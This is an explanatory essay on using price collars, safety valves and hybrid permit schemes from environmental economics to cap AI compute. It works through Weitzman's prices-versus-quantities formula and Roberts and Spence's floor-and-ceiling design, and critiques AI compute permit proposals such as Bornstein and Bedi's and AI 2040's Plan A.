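# Price collars, safety valves and hybrid caps for AI compute

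## Caps, charges and what a regulator does not know

A hybrid cap limits a harmful activity by combining two older tools, a fixed number of permits and a fixed price. The regulator issues tradable permits up to a limit, sells extra ones at a high set price, and keeps the permit price from falling below a low one. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence described the scheme for pollution in 1976, and several carbon markets run versions of it. The same design could limit compute, the processing that specialised chips do to train and run AI models. A regulator usually has to choose a limit or a price without knowing what the activity is worth to the firms that do it. Economists had worked out this problem in 1974, and the case for a hybrid cap starts from it.

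### Why compute

Engineers count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic) or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). FLOP is sometimes confused with FLOPS. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the number of calculations in a training run and FLOPS for the speed of a chip or cluster, in operations per second.

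Proposals to limit AI often focus on compute because data and algorithms are harder to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost. Nobody can recall the copies. Chips, by contrast, have finite throughput, their owners can cut users off, and inspectors can count them. Large clusters are also conspicuous because they draw so much power. A system of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the field uses as a standard unit of compute, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

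Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI separately estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by then, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million of those. A permit scheme would have to settle who must hold the permit for a rented chip, the owner or the renter. It would also need an exchange rate between types of chip. Epoch AI converts them by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which only roughly reflects how useful they are in practice.

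Lawmakers already use compute as a regulatory threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and puts extra duties on its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls training compute by far the most common threshold metric in AI policy, and gives practical reasons for using it. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the figure.

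Compute is a loose proxy for danger, partly because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls as algorithms improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would take about $3 \times 10^{24}$ in a year at the slow end of that range, and less than $2 \times 10^{23}$ at the fast end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and, because of this decline, restrictions on research as well.

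Developers can also use more compute at inference to make up for less in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. A limit on training compute alone would miss the second model. Units of compute also differ in the harm they do. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, notes that a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, while a FLOP of frontier research is not interchangeable with a FLOP in a startup. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several rules for slowing AI companies, including minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for safety research, and calls them imperfect proxies for the real aim of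 lowering risk.

Any figure for the damage from one more unit of compute averages over very different uses and becomes outdated. The economics of charges and permits takes such a figure as given.

### A charge and a cap, with everything known

Under a charge, each firm uses as much compute as it likes and pays a fee for every chip-hour. The economist Martin Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, traces the idea to Arthur Pigou, who introduced it for pollution in 1920. *Position* (2026), a paper that mainly argues for taxing AI output by the token, treats a tax per FLOP as one of the most serious alternatives, possibly easier to audit but less flexible. Under a cap with tradable permits, the regulator issues a fixed number of permits, each a right to use one unit of compute, and firms buy and sell them. Weitzman credits this idea to J. H. Dales in 1968.

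Suppose there are two AI firms, and one permit covers one chip-hour. Firm A's first chip-hour each month is worth $12 after running costs, and the value of a further hour falls by 20 cents for every million hours used. Firm B's first hour is worth $8, and the value falls at the same rate. With no rule, each firm runs chips until another hour is worth nothing to it. Firm A uses 60 million hours a month and Firm B uses 40 million, for a total of 100 million.

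The regulator wants the two firms to use a total of 60 million chip-hours a month. It can charge $4 per chip-hour, and A will then use 40 million hours and B 20 million, because the last hour is worth $4 to each. Or it can give each firm 30 million permits. At 30 million hours, one more hour is worth $6 to A, while B's last hour is worth only $2, so A buys permits from B until A has 40 million and B has 20 million, with permits trading at $4. The only difference is that the charge raises $240 million a month for the regulator, while the free permits raise nothing. Montgomery proved the general equivalence in 1972.

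The target depends on two curves. The marginal cost of the restriction is what firms lose by giving up one more chip-hour. In the example, it is zero when firms use 100 million hours and rises by 10 cents for each million they give up, reaching $4 at 60 million. Marginal damage is the expected harm from one more chip-hour. The best total is where the two are equal, because beyond that point an extra hour causes more expected harm than firms gain from it. If marginal damage at 60 million hours is $4, the right cap is 60 million and the right charge is $4, and a regulator who knows both curves can set either one.

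### When the value of compute is uncertain

No regulator knows the cost curve that well. Weitzman remarked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that even the engineers closest to production could not say beforehand how to reach a given output most cheaply. For compute, the regulator's uncertainty is likely to be large, since one successful product can change what a chip-hour earns.

Suppose every chip-hour is worth either $2 more or $2 less than the regulator expected, with even odds, and the regulator has to commit before it finds out which. A charge holds the price at $4 and lets the quantity change, while a cap holds the quantity at 60 million chip-hours and lets the price change. The best response depends on how fast marginal damage rises with use, so the table below gives two cases. Marginal damage rises by 2 cents per million chip-hours in the flat case and by 20 cents in the steep case.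 In both cases, it is $4 at 60 million chip-hours.

| Value of a chip-hour | Use under a $4 charge | Permit price under a cap of 60 million | Best use if damage is flat | Best use if damage is steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 above expectation | 80 million | $6 | 77 million | 67 million |
| $2 below expectation | 40 million | $2 | 43 million | 53 million |

When damage is flat and the value is high, firms under the charge use 20 million more chip-hours than the cap would allow. Those hours are worth $100 million (an average of $5 each) and do $84 million of damage ($4.20 each), so the charge yields $16 million more net benefit than the cap. When the value is low, firms under the charge give up 20 million hours that were worth $60 million to them and would have done $76 million of damage, so the charge is again better by $16 million.

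When damage rises steeply, the ranking reverses and the cap does better than the charge. In the high-value case, the extra hours under the charge now do an average of $6 of damage each, or $120 million in total, but add only $100 million of value, so the charge does $20 million worse than the cap. It also does $20 million worse in the low-value case, where firms give up $60 million of value to avoid $40 million of damage.

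### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman's 1974 result covers all such cases at once. In words, a charge does better than a cap when marginal cost is steeper than marginal damage, and a cap does better when marginal damage is the steeper of the two. As a formula:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\,(c - d)$$

- $\Delta$ is the advantage of prices: the expected net benefit to society under the best charge, minus the expected net benefit under the best cap. A negative $\Delta$ favours the cap.
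- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the cost shock, that is, the average squared gap between actual and expected marginal cost.
- $c$ is the slope of marginal cost: how much the cost of giving up one more unit rises with each unit given up.
- $d$ is the slope of marginal damage: how much the harm from one more unit rises with each unit used.

Both slopes are absolute values here. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997) follows Weitzman in using the benefits of cutting back, whose slope is negative, so its formula has a plus sign inside the bracket. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.1, so the fraction is 200. In millions of dollars a month, $\Delta$ is 16 with flat damage ($d = 0.02$) and $-20$ with steep damage ($d = 0.2$). Both results match the direct count.

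Pizer explains why the slopes matter by asking what the regulator would have chosen with hindsight. If the marginal damage curve is flat, the right price hardly changes with news about costs. In the example, it ranges from $3.67 to $4.33 while the right quantity ranges from 43 to 77 million, so a price fixed in advance is close to the right one. If the curve is steep, the right quantity varies much less, and a fixed cap is closer. Greater uncertainty about cost increases the loss from choosing the wrong instrument but does not change which instrument is better.

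In Pizer's simulations of climate policy, the best carbon tax yielded $337 billion in net benefits and the best permit system $69 billion. Each extra ton of carbon does about the same damage over the life of a policy, because a few years of emissions add little to the stock already in the air. The same may not hold for compute, where a threshold beyond which damage jumps would make the damage curve very steep. Weitzman also noticed that his formula is lopsided. $\Delta$ falls towards minus infinity as $d$ grows without limit, or as $c$ shrinks towards zero while $d$ stays positive. An equally large advantage for prices requires both slopes to be near zero, with $c$ still greater than $d$. He took this as a reason for caution with prices when the slopes are uncertain. His example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights and waiting to see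 how many planes turn up would be efficient, but it could be disastrous if too few came.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the curves are straight lines and that the shock raises or lowers the whole marginal cost curve without changing its slope. Weitzman defended this as a good approximation near the planned quantity when uncertainty about cost is small. That condition is hard to meet in an industry where the value of a chip-hour might double. The formula also assumes that the cap always binds. Pizer found that a carbon cap of 12 billion tons for 2010 would have been above actual emissions in about half of his simulated outcomes, and so would have had no effect in those. In the compute example, if the value of a chip-hour fell by $5, firms would want only 50 million hours, and a cap of 60 million would have no effect.

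If shocks to cost and shocks to damage are independent, uncertainty about damage drops out of the formula because it hurts a charge and a cap equally. Having little idea how dangerous compute is then gives a regulator no reason to prefer one over the other, so long as the slopes are known. But independence looks doubtful for AI. An advance that makes a chip-hour more valuable to firms may well make it more dangerous too, and Weitzman showed that this kind of correlation favours the cap. In the flat case, if marginal damage moves up or down by just $1 along with the $2 change in value, the charge goes from being $16 million better than the cap to $4 million worse.

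The regulator also sets the policy in advance and keeps it fixed until the next revision. If it could adjust a charge or a cap continually, and firms responded at once, it would not matter which one it chose. Weitzman's 2018 paper concerns policies revised perhaps every five to ten years. With algorithms improving at the rates Barnett cites, a compute rule would need revising far more often, and the choice between a charge and a cap matters less as revisions become more frequent.

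### One number or several

The comparison also restricts the regulator to announcing a single price or a single quantity, and this restriction is the easiest to drop. In the example, the regulator could do better by letting the price of a chip-hour follow the marginal damage curve as total use rises. With steep damage, the price would be $2.67 when firms together use 53 million hours and $5.33 when they use 67 million. Firms would then settle at the best total in either case, and the regulator would not need to know beforehand which case it was in.

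Weitzman wrote in 1974 that there was "no good a priori reason" to consider only a single price or a single quantity, and he mentioned a two-tiered price as one alternative. He set the alternatives aside because those two signals are simple and familiar, and because complicated instructions have drawbacks. The scheme that Roberts and Spence published two years later, a cap with one price above it and one below, is a coarse version of the schedule and takes only three numbers to specify. A regulator can therefore combine prices with a cap and still keep the rule fairly simple.

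## How Roberts and Spence combine permits with a price ceiling and a price floor

If the price of compute follows the marginal damage curve, total use adjusts to the value of compute without anyone revising the rule. Weitzman argued in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978) that firms will not take a rule seriously if they expect it to change soon. He added that true costs become known only after firms have made investments that are hard to reverse. Data centres are investments of this kind. Roberts and Spence showed in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976) how a regulator could use two fixed prices to make a permit system adjust automatically.

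### What a firm pays

The regulator issues a fixed number of permits, $L$, either free or at auction, and firms trade them. A firm that uses more compute than its permits cover pays a penalty $p$ for each extra unit. A firm that uses less receives a subsidy $s$ for each unused permit. Paying the penalty is the same as buying an extra permit from the regulator, so $p$ is the price ceiling. Taking the subsidy is the same as selling a permit back, so $s$ is the price floor. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) describe the scheme this way in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* and solve a version with linear curves.

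If permits trade at a market price $m$, the scheme costs firm $i$

$$K_i = m\,\ell_i + p\,\max(q_i-\ell_i,\,0) - s\,\max(\ell_i-q_i,\,0)$$

- $q_i$ is the compute that the firm uses.
- $\ell_i$ is the number of permits it holds when the regulator settles accounts.
- $\max(x,\,0)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the firm either pays the penalty or receives the subsidy, never both.

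Any permits the firm got free reduce this cost by their market value. The reduction is the same however much compute the firm uses, so it doesn't change the firm's best choice.

The subsidy $s$ must not be higher than the penalty $p$. Otherwise a company could put its permits in one subsidiary and its chips in another, collect $s$ on the idle permits and pay $p$ on the chips. It would make money without giving up any compute.

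### Why the permit price stays between the two

If $m$ were above $p$, every firm would rather pay the penalty than hold a permit. They would all try to sell, and the price would fall. If $m$ were below $s$, anyone could buy a permit, leave it unused and collect $s$, for a sure profit of $s - m$. Firms would want as many permits as they could get, and the price would rise. The market can therefore settle only at a price from $s$ to $p$.

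When the permit price $m$ is strictly between $s$ and $p$, each firm holds exactly as many permits as it uses units of compute. With one permit fewer, it would save $m$ but pay $p$, and with one more, it would pay $m$ but get back only $s$. Total use therefore equals $L$.

This gives three regimes, depending on what the last unit of compute is worth when firms together use exactly $L$. That value is also the permit price under a hard cap.

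- If that value is below $s$, the permit price is $s$. Firms use less than $L$, and the regulator pays them for the unused permits.
- If it is between $s$ and $p$, the permit price equals that value and firms use exactly $L$.
- If it is above $p$, the permit price is $p$. Firms use more than $L$ and pay for the excess.

In every regime, using one more unit of compute costs a firm $m$, whether it buys a permit, pays the penalty or gives up the subsidy. Each firm therefore adds compute until its last unit is worth $m$, so moving compute between firms could not raise its total value. Kennedy and colleagues point out that this holds for the firms' actual costs, even though the regulator knew only the probabilities of different costs when it set the rule.

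For the two AI firms in the earlier example, the regulator issues 60 million permits a month. Each permit covers one chip-hour, and the permit price has a floor of $3 and a ceiling of $5.

| Value of a chip-hour | Permit price under a hard cap | Permit price with the collar | Use by Firm A | Use by Firm B | Total use | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 above expectation | $6 | $5 | 45 million | 25 million | 70 million | Firms pay $50 million |
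| As expected | $4 | $4 | 40 million | 20 million | 60 million | None |
| $2 below expectation | $2 | $3 | 35 million | 15 million | 50 million | Regulator pays $30 million |

Roberts and Spence saw the permits as protection against very high pollution, and the charges as a reason for firms to cut pollution further when doing so turned out to be cheap. In this example, when compute is worth more than expected, firms use 70 million chip-hours, while a flat $4 charge would have led to 80 million. When compute is worth less than expected, firms give up 10 million chip-hours that a hard cap would have let them use. The protection is only partial, because any firm willing to pay $5 can go beyond its permits.

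The floor also costs the regulator money. A regulator that auctions enough of the permits can avoid this by refusing to sell any below $s$.

### Why the best hybrid is never worse than a cap or a charge

The regulator can reproduce either of the simpler rules, a hard cap or a fixed charge, by choosing $L$, $s$ and $p$. If $s$ is zero and $p$ is so high that no firm would pay it, the scheme is a hard cap. If $s$ and $p$ are both $4, the permit price is always $4 and firms respond as they would to a $4 charge. Pizer instead produces a charge by issuing so few permits that firms always have to buy more at the ceiling. Because the best cap and the best charge are both among the regulator's options, the best hybrid must do at least as well as either in expectation.

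A badly chosen hybrid has no such guarantee. With the steep damage curve from the earlier example and even odds of the high and low values, the $3–$5 collar yields $5 million a month more than the cap and $25 million more than the charge. With the flat curve, it yields $14 million more than the cap but $2 million less than the charge. A collar of $3.67 to $4.33 would beat the charge in the flat case, but by less than $1 million a month. Pizer also found that, for carbon, the best hybrid did only slightly better than the best tax.

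### A base example

A simpler example, with its own units, makes the gains easier to compare. Let $Q$ be total compute. The marginal value of compute is $100 + \theta - Q$, where $\theta$ is a shock that the regulator cannot foresee and is equally likely to be −30, 0 or +30. Expected marginal damage is $Q$, so the 50th unit of compute does 50 of expected damage.

The best total is $Q = (100+\theta)/2$, where marginal value equals marginal damage. This is 35, 50 or 65, depending on the shock. The gap between marginal value and marginal damage grows by 2 with each unit away from the best total. If actual use is $x$ units away, the loss is the area of a triangle with base $x$ and height $2x$, which is $x^2$.

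| Shock $\theta$ | Best use | Use under a cap of 50 | Use under a charge of 50 | Use under a cap of 50 with a 35–65 collar | Permit price with the collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 35 | 50 (loss 225) | 20 (loss 225) | 35 (no loss) | 35 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 (no loss) | 50 (no loss) | 50 (no loss) | 50 |
| +30 | 65 | 50 (loss 225) | 80 (loss 225) | 65 (no loss) | 65 |

The cap and the charge each lose 150 on average, out of a best possible net benefit of 2,650, while the hybrid loses nothing. The cap and the charge tie because the two curves are equally steep, which is the break-even point in Weitzman's 1974 comparison.

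The collar also reduces the loss if the regulator picks the wrong cap. A hard cap of 30 would lose 550 on average, but adding the 35–65 collar would cut the loss to about 83. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit-Trading Instruments* (2003), a consultancy report for Britain's Environment Agency, credits this point to Yohe, who argued that a ceiling would prevent enormous losses if the emission cuts agreed at Kyoto turned out to be too severe. If the cap is too loose, a floor is needed to limit the loss. In the example, a hard cap of 70 also loses 550 on average, and the collar again cuts this to about 83.

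### A step along the damage curve

The zero appears only because there are just three possible shocks. The reason is the shape of the price schedule that the firms face as a group. Each unit up to $L$ costs them $s$, because using it means giving up the subsidy, and each unit beyond $L$ costs $p$. On a graph of price against total use, this schedule is a single step, flat at $s$, vertical at $L$ and flat again at $p$. A pure charge would be a horizontal line, and a pure cap would be a vertical one.

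According to Oxera, the regulator aims to bring this joint price schedule as close as possible to the marginal damage curve. A step can follow a rising line more closely than a horizontal or vertical line can. In the base example, the schedule only has to match the damage line at 35, 50 and 65 units, and the regulator can choose three numbers, so the step can pass through all three points.

With more possible shocks, the hybrid cannot produce the best total for every one. Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to take any value from −30 to +30. At a shock of +15, the permit price under the cap is exactly 65, so firms have no reason to buy extra permits at the ceiling. They stay at 50 units, although the best total is 57.5, and the loss is about 56. Averaged over all shocks, the cap and the charge each lose 75, while the hybrid with the 35–65 collar loses 18.75.

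A narrower collar, 40 to 60, now has the lowest average loss, 8.3. With a ceiling of 65, total use never goes above 65, so firms that buy extra permits pay more than the marginal damage in all but the most extreme case. The hybrid still removes most, but not all, of the loss from a pure cap or charge.

Kennedy and colleagues ran a similar test in a computer simulation, drawing two firms' costs at random 30,000 times. On average, the two-price scheme cost society 0.21% more than the ideal outcome, and the best single tax cost 0.71% more. In the worst draws, the figures were 5.0% and 12.2%. The tax also does well on average, partly because marginal cost in their model is eight times as steep as marginal damage. The firms' own spending on pollution control was further from the ideal, averaging 4% above it under the two-price scheme and 15% above it under the tax.

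Roberts and Spence showed how a regulator can use several types of permit to add price steps and follow the damage curve more closely. Each permit covers one unit of use, but the subsidy for leaving it unused depends on its type. Firms therefore use the permits with the lowest subsidy first. In the base example with a continuous shock, the regulator might issue 44 permits with a subsidy of 38 and 12 more with a subsidy of 50, and set the penalty at 62. The joint price of compute would then be 38 up to 44 units, 50 from 44 to 56 units, and 62 above 56. The average loss would fall from 8.3 to 3.

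As the number of permit types grows, the steps merge into the marginal damage curve and the loss goes to zero, but each addition is worth less than the one before. In the example, moving from a hard cap to a cap with a collar saves almost 67, and the second type of permit saves only another 5. Kennedy and colleagues note that Collinge and Oates proposed essentially the same system in 1982, with numbered permits that rent at different prices. Oxera warns that sliding scales of this kind can be very complex, both for the regulator that runs them and for firms trying to work out what they will pay.

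### Weitzman's smooth schedule

Weitzman took a different route in 1978 and gave each firm its own smooth price schedule, with no permits to trade. He wrote it as a reward for output. As a charge on compute, it becomes

$$P_i(q_i) = t\,q_i + \frac{w}{2}\,(q_i-\hat q_i)^2$$

- $t$ is an ordinary charge per unit, equal to marginal damage at the planned total.
- $\hat q_i$ is a target for firm $i$, the amount that would be best if every value turned out as expected.
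- $w$ is the weight on missing the target.

Under this schedule, the firm's next unit costs $t + w(q_i - \hat q_i)$, which is more than $t$ when the firm is above its target and less than $t$ when it is below. The rule is a pure charge when $w$ is zero and a quota when $w$ is very large. Weitzman showed that the best weight $w$ is normally between these extremes, so a regulator can announce both a price and a target without contradiction.

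If the shocks to different firms are independent, the best weight equals the slope of the marginal damage curve. The weight should be larger if the shocks tend to move together, because a firm that expands is then probably expanding alongside its rivals. For $n$ identical firms whose shocks always coincide, Weitzman's condition makes the weight $n$ times the slope. Shocks to AI companies may well move together, since a better algorithm or a new kind of product can raise the value of compute for all of them at once. The weight should also be larger if compute becomes more dangerous when it becomes more valuable.

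Weitzman's scheme needs a separate target for each firm because a single rising price schedule for everyone would divide compute badly. Suppose the regulator in the two-firm example sets the price of each firm's next chip-hour at 13.3 cents for every million hours the firm already uses. Firm A stops at 36 million hours and Firm B at 24 million. The total is the 60 million hours the regulator wanted, but A's last hour is worth $4.80 and B's $3.20. Moving an hour from B to A would add $1.60 of value without changing the total.

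Separate targets correct this on average, but not when a particular firm's compute turns out to be worth more or less than the regulator expected. Permit trading corrects it in every case, and the regulator has to set only a total. In a permit market, what a firm pays also depends on how much compute its rivals want, because their demand affects the permit price. Weitzman had ruled out this link between firms by assuming that a firm's payment could depend only on its own output.

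In the simulation by Kennedy and colleagues, Roberts and Spence's scheme did better on average because it allows trading. It cost society 0.21% more than the ideal, compared with 0.30% for Weitzman's scheme. But Weitzman's scheme had the better worst case, 2.7% against 5.0%, probably because his price keeps rising with use, while Roberts and Spence's ceiling price stays the same however much compute firms add. The worst case may matter more than the average to a regulator who is mainly worried about extreme outcomes.

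### What the argument takes for granted

The case for the hybrid assumes that the regulator knows the expected marginal damage at each level of use and, as in Weitzman's 1974 comparison, that any uncertainty about damage is unrelated to the value of compute. Marginal damage also has to rise with use, so that total damage is convex. Oxera notes that a hybrid is useful only in this case, because the penalty can come after the subsidy on the schedule but not before it. If marginal damage fell beyond some point, a price that rises with use would not match it.

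The damage curve must not jump either. Weitzman's model assumes smooth curves, and Roberts and Spence's steps approximate a curve well only if it has no sudden breaks. A firm at the ceiling pays the same price for the unit that crosses a dangerous threshold as for the unit before it. In the base example, the cap of 50 alone would keep firms below a threshold at 60 units, but with the ceiling they would cross it whenever the shock was +30.

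To choose the best prices, the regulator also needs to know how likely each of the three regimes is and what compute would be worth in each. Kennedy and colleagues call this a significant information requirement. They could find an exact solution only for two firms whose costs the regulator considers equally likely to fall anywhere in a known range.

Trading has to be cheap and competitive. Pizer assumes that it costs firms almost nothing, but Oxera cites brokerage fees of 5% in the American market for sulphur dioxide permits. It also cites a water pollution scheme on the Fox River that reportedly failed because high transaction costs left nothing to gain from trade. A hybrid also has the expense of administering the ceiling.

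Market power is a greater concern for compute, because five companies own most of it. A large developer might buy up permits to keep them from its rivals. The ceiling limits the damage, since the rivals can always buy from the regulator at $p$. The floor makes hoarding cheaper, because the developer gets $s$ back and so loses only $m - s$ on each idle permit. Oxera suggests making permits expire regularly or setting aside a share for new entrants. It also reports work by Moledina and colleagues suggesting that firms may keep the permit price high so that the regulator issues more permits in the next period.

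Enforcement has to be perfect, or close to it. Kennedy and colleagues assume that the regulator can observe and verify every firm's emissions. The equivalent for compute is an accurate count of each firm's chip-hours. The penalty $p$ applies only to use that a firm declares, so it does not by itself deter firms from hiding use. If the ceiling is $5 and the regulator catches one hidden chip-hour in four, the fine has to be above $20 per hour to make honest payment cheaper. The floor adds another incentive to hide use, because a firm can report the permit for a hidden hour as unused and collect the subsidy.

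## Compute caps proposed for AI and what each allows when it binds

A cap on compute binds when firms want more than it allows. Under Roberts and Spence's scheme, a firm can then exceed the cap by paying the ceiling price. Proposals for AI instead either let firms trade permits or forbid training runs above a certain size. In both cases, what a firm can do in practice also depends on the penalty for exceeding the limit, which can act as a price ceiling even if nobody intended it to.

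### Permits for inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for inference, the computing used to answer users. They worry that the cost of computing keeps academics and small companies out of the field, and that AI's electricity use raises carbon emissions. They leave training out because they think capping it would harm leading research. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model without a permit. By their estimate, OpenAI uses around $10^{27}$ FLOP a year to answer its users, and the largest training runs are approaching the same figure.

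Each year, the regulator gives free permits to every company that uses more than a set amount of compute. Companies can sell the permits they do not need or keep them for later years. The permits are free because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. The allocation is

$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i, \qquad F_i = \frac{A_i}{E_i}$$

- $A_i$ is the number of permits that company $i$ gets, in units of power.
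- $O_i$ is the company's output, which here means the FLOP it uses.
- $B$ is the benchmark, the power per FLOP that the regulator considers efficient.
- $C_i$ is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator can raise it for clean energy or lower it to punish past violations.
- $E_i$ is the power per FLOP that the company actually needs.
- $F_i$ is the number of FLOP that its permits cover.

With $C_i$ at 1, a company that matches the benchmark gets enough permits for all the compute it already uses. A company that needs half as much power per FLOP as the benchmark gets permits for twice its use and can sell the surplus. A company that needs 25% more power per FLOP than the benchmark gets permits for only 80% of its use.

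This formula does not fix the total. If every company doubles its compute, $O_i$ doubles and so does the number of permits. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. But $F_i$ equals $O_i C_i B / E_i$, so if $B$ and $E_i$ both fall by 10%, the permits cover as many FLOP as before, each using less power. The scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap. That may suit a policy aimed at emissions, but it would not stop compute from growing.

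### Why the theorem describes a charge

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies use less compute under their scheme than without it. In their model, a company chooses how much compute to use and how many permits to trade:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; -x^{-k} - a x + b y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le F_i,\;\; x \ge 0$$

- $x$ is the number of FLOP the company uses.
- $y$ is the number of FLOP it sells permits for, and is negative if it buys.
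- $x^{-k}$ measures how badly the model performs. It falls as compute rises, but by less and less, and $k$ sets how fast.
- $a$ is the cost of running one FLOP.
- $b$ is the price of a permit for one FLOP.

An idle permit earns nothing within the year, so the company sells every permit it does not use, and $y = F_i - x$. The objective then becomes $-x^{-k} - (a+b)x + bF_i$. The last term is the value of the free permits, which does not depend on $x$. The best choice is

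$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

Without the scheme, $b$ is zero and $x^*$ is larger, so the theorem is correct. But $x^*$ does not depend on $F_i$, so a larger allocation makes the company richer without changing how much compute it uses. A charge of $b$ per FLOP would lead to the same use, whatever the cap.

Suppose $k$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.01. The company uses 10 units of compute without the scheme and 7.07 units when permits cost 0.01. If it gets permits for 10 units, it sells the surplus and ends up better off than without the scheme. If it gets permits for 5, it buys another 2.07 and ends up worse off, but it still uses 7.07.

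Suppose there are two such companies, each with permits for 5 units. At a price of 0.01, they together want 14.1 units, and nobody can sell them the missing 4.1. In a real market, the price would rise to 0.03, and each would use 5. If each had permits for 10 units, both would want to sell, the price would fall to zero, and they would use as much compute as they would without the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi hold $b$ fixed, which leaves out this price adjustment. Their theorem shows that a charge reduces compute, but not that their cap does.

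The price could stay at $b$ only if the regulator sold permits at $b$ to every company that was short and bought back any surplus at the same price, which would make the scheme a pure charge. Bornstein and Bedi use one price for both buying and selling, so their scheme has no collar. Their regulator also sells no extra permits. A company that exceeds its permits faces a harsh penalty and a tax, but they give no figure for either.

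The theorem also assumes $F_i$ is fixed, although the allocation formula ties it to the company's own use. Bornstein and Bedi suggest measuring output with something like the EU carbon market's two-year rolling average. Using one more FLOP this year would then raise a company's average by half a FLOP in each of the next two years. A company at the benchmark would get back permits for a whole FLOP. It would pay $b$ now and recover most of it later, so even the charge would be weaker than the theorem implies.

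### Plan A's permits for robots and chips

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains a permit scheme whose purpose is closer to preventing catastrophe. In this scenario, governments delay superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, until 2040. The group presents the main path, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under Plan A, the United States and China strike a verified deal in 2029, and most other countries join. The members later cap their production of robots and AI chips, and governments auction permits for both.

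More compute can be dangerous even if nobody is using it to train a dangerous model. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, says that if the deal collapsed after some years, countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as they had at the start. Slower growth in compute would reduce that danger and give people more time to adjust to automation.

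In the scenario, the members agree to limit growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year, but Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year. Over three years, production could grow 64-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. Other figures from the scenario fit the lower rate better. The American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the United States gets 35% of compute, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%, and that the world total reaches 60 billion in 2034. If the American share was already 35% in 2032, the world total was about 14 billion that year and grew roughly fourfold over the next two years, or one doubling a year. The fourfold annual limit may refer to a different period or a different quantity.

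The American cap on robots in 2032 is 80 million, and permits cost on the order of $200,000 per robot. A firm that wants one more robot must outbid another buyer for a permit. The $200,000 is a market price, not a price ceiling, so a jump in demand would raise it without adding any robots. The plan's rules on how firms use their chips apply however many permits a firm holds. As Hamamoto describes them, developers need a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and must make almost all their research visible. In 2035, when AI matches the top experts in every field, everyone stops scaling up AI capabilities.

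Governments pay out most of the permit fees to the public. According to Hamamoto, every American adult gets a Citizen's Dividend of $45,000 in 2032, rising to about $1 million by 2035. If firms paid $200,000 once for each of 80 million robots, the government would collect $16 trillion. A $45,000 dividend for roughly 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion, so the two figures are compatible. Both come from a scenario in which the American economy grows by about 50% in one year.

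The dividend also gives voters a stake in the number of permits. In the earlier example with two AI firms, auctioning 40 million permits a month would raise $240 million, and auctioning 50 million would raise $250 million. Voters would then get a larger dividend from a looser cap, even if the extra chips increased the risk. Above 50 million permits, revenue falls as the cap loosens, so the same voters would have a reason to keep it tight. Whether a dividend leads voters to favor a looser or tighter cap therefore depends on how strongly the permit price reacts to supply.

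*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A specifies how governments will see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but barely specifies how they will decide which uses to allow. This is only partly right for the permit scheme, because inspectors can check a cap on chips and robots by counting, and the country shares settle much of what governments would otherwise argue about. But counting does not determine what happens if a country issues 3% too many permits. Destroying its data centres would be grossly disproportionate, and without a milder penalty the country would lose nothing and gain auction revenue from the extra permits. One remedy would be to make it pay the other members a fixed amount for every permit above the cap, which would turn a hard cap between states into a hybrid one.

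Plan A has a more unusual way to exceed a cap on consumer chips, the kind in home computers and game consoles. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the plan would not restrict these chips unless their production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels. Governments could then require permits for them, have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or do both. If governments did both, manufacturers would need permits for ordinary chips but could make unlimited redesigned ones. Manufacturers could therefore exceed the cap by changing the product, but not by paying a fee.

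### Limits on the size of a training run

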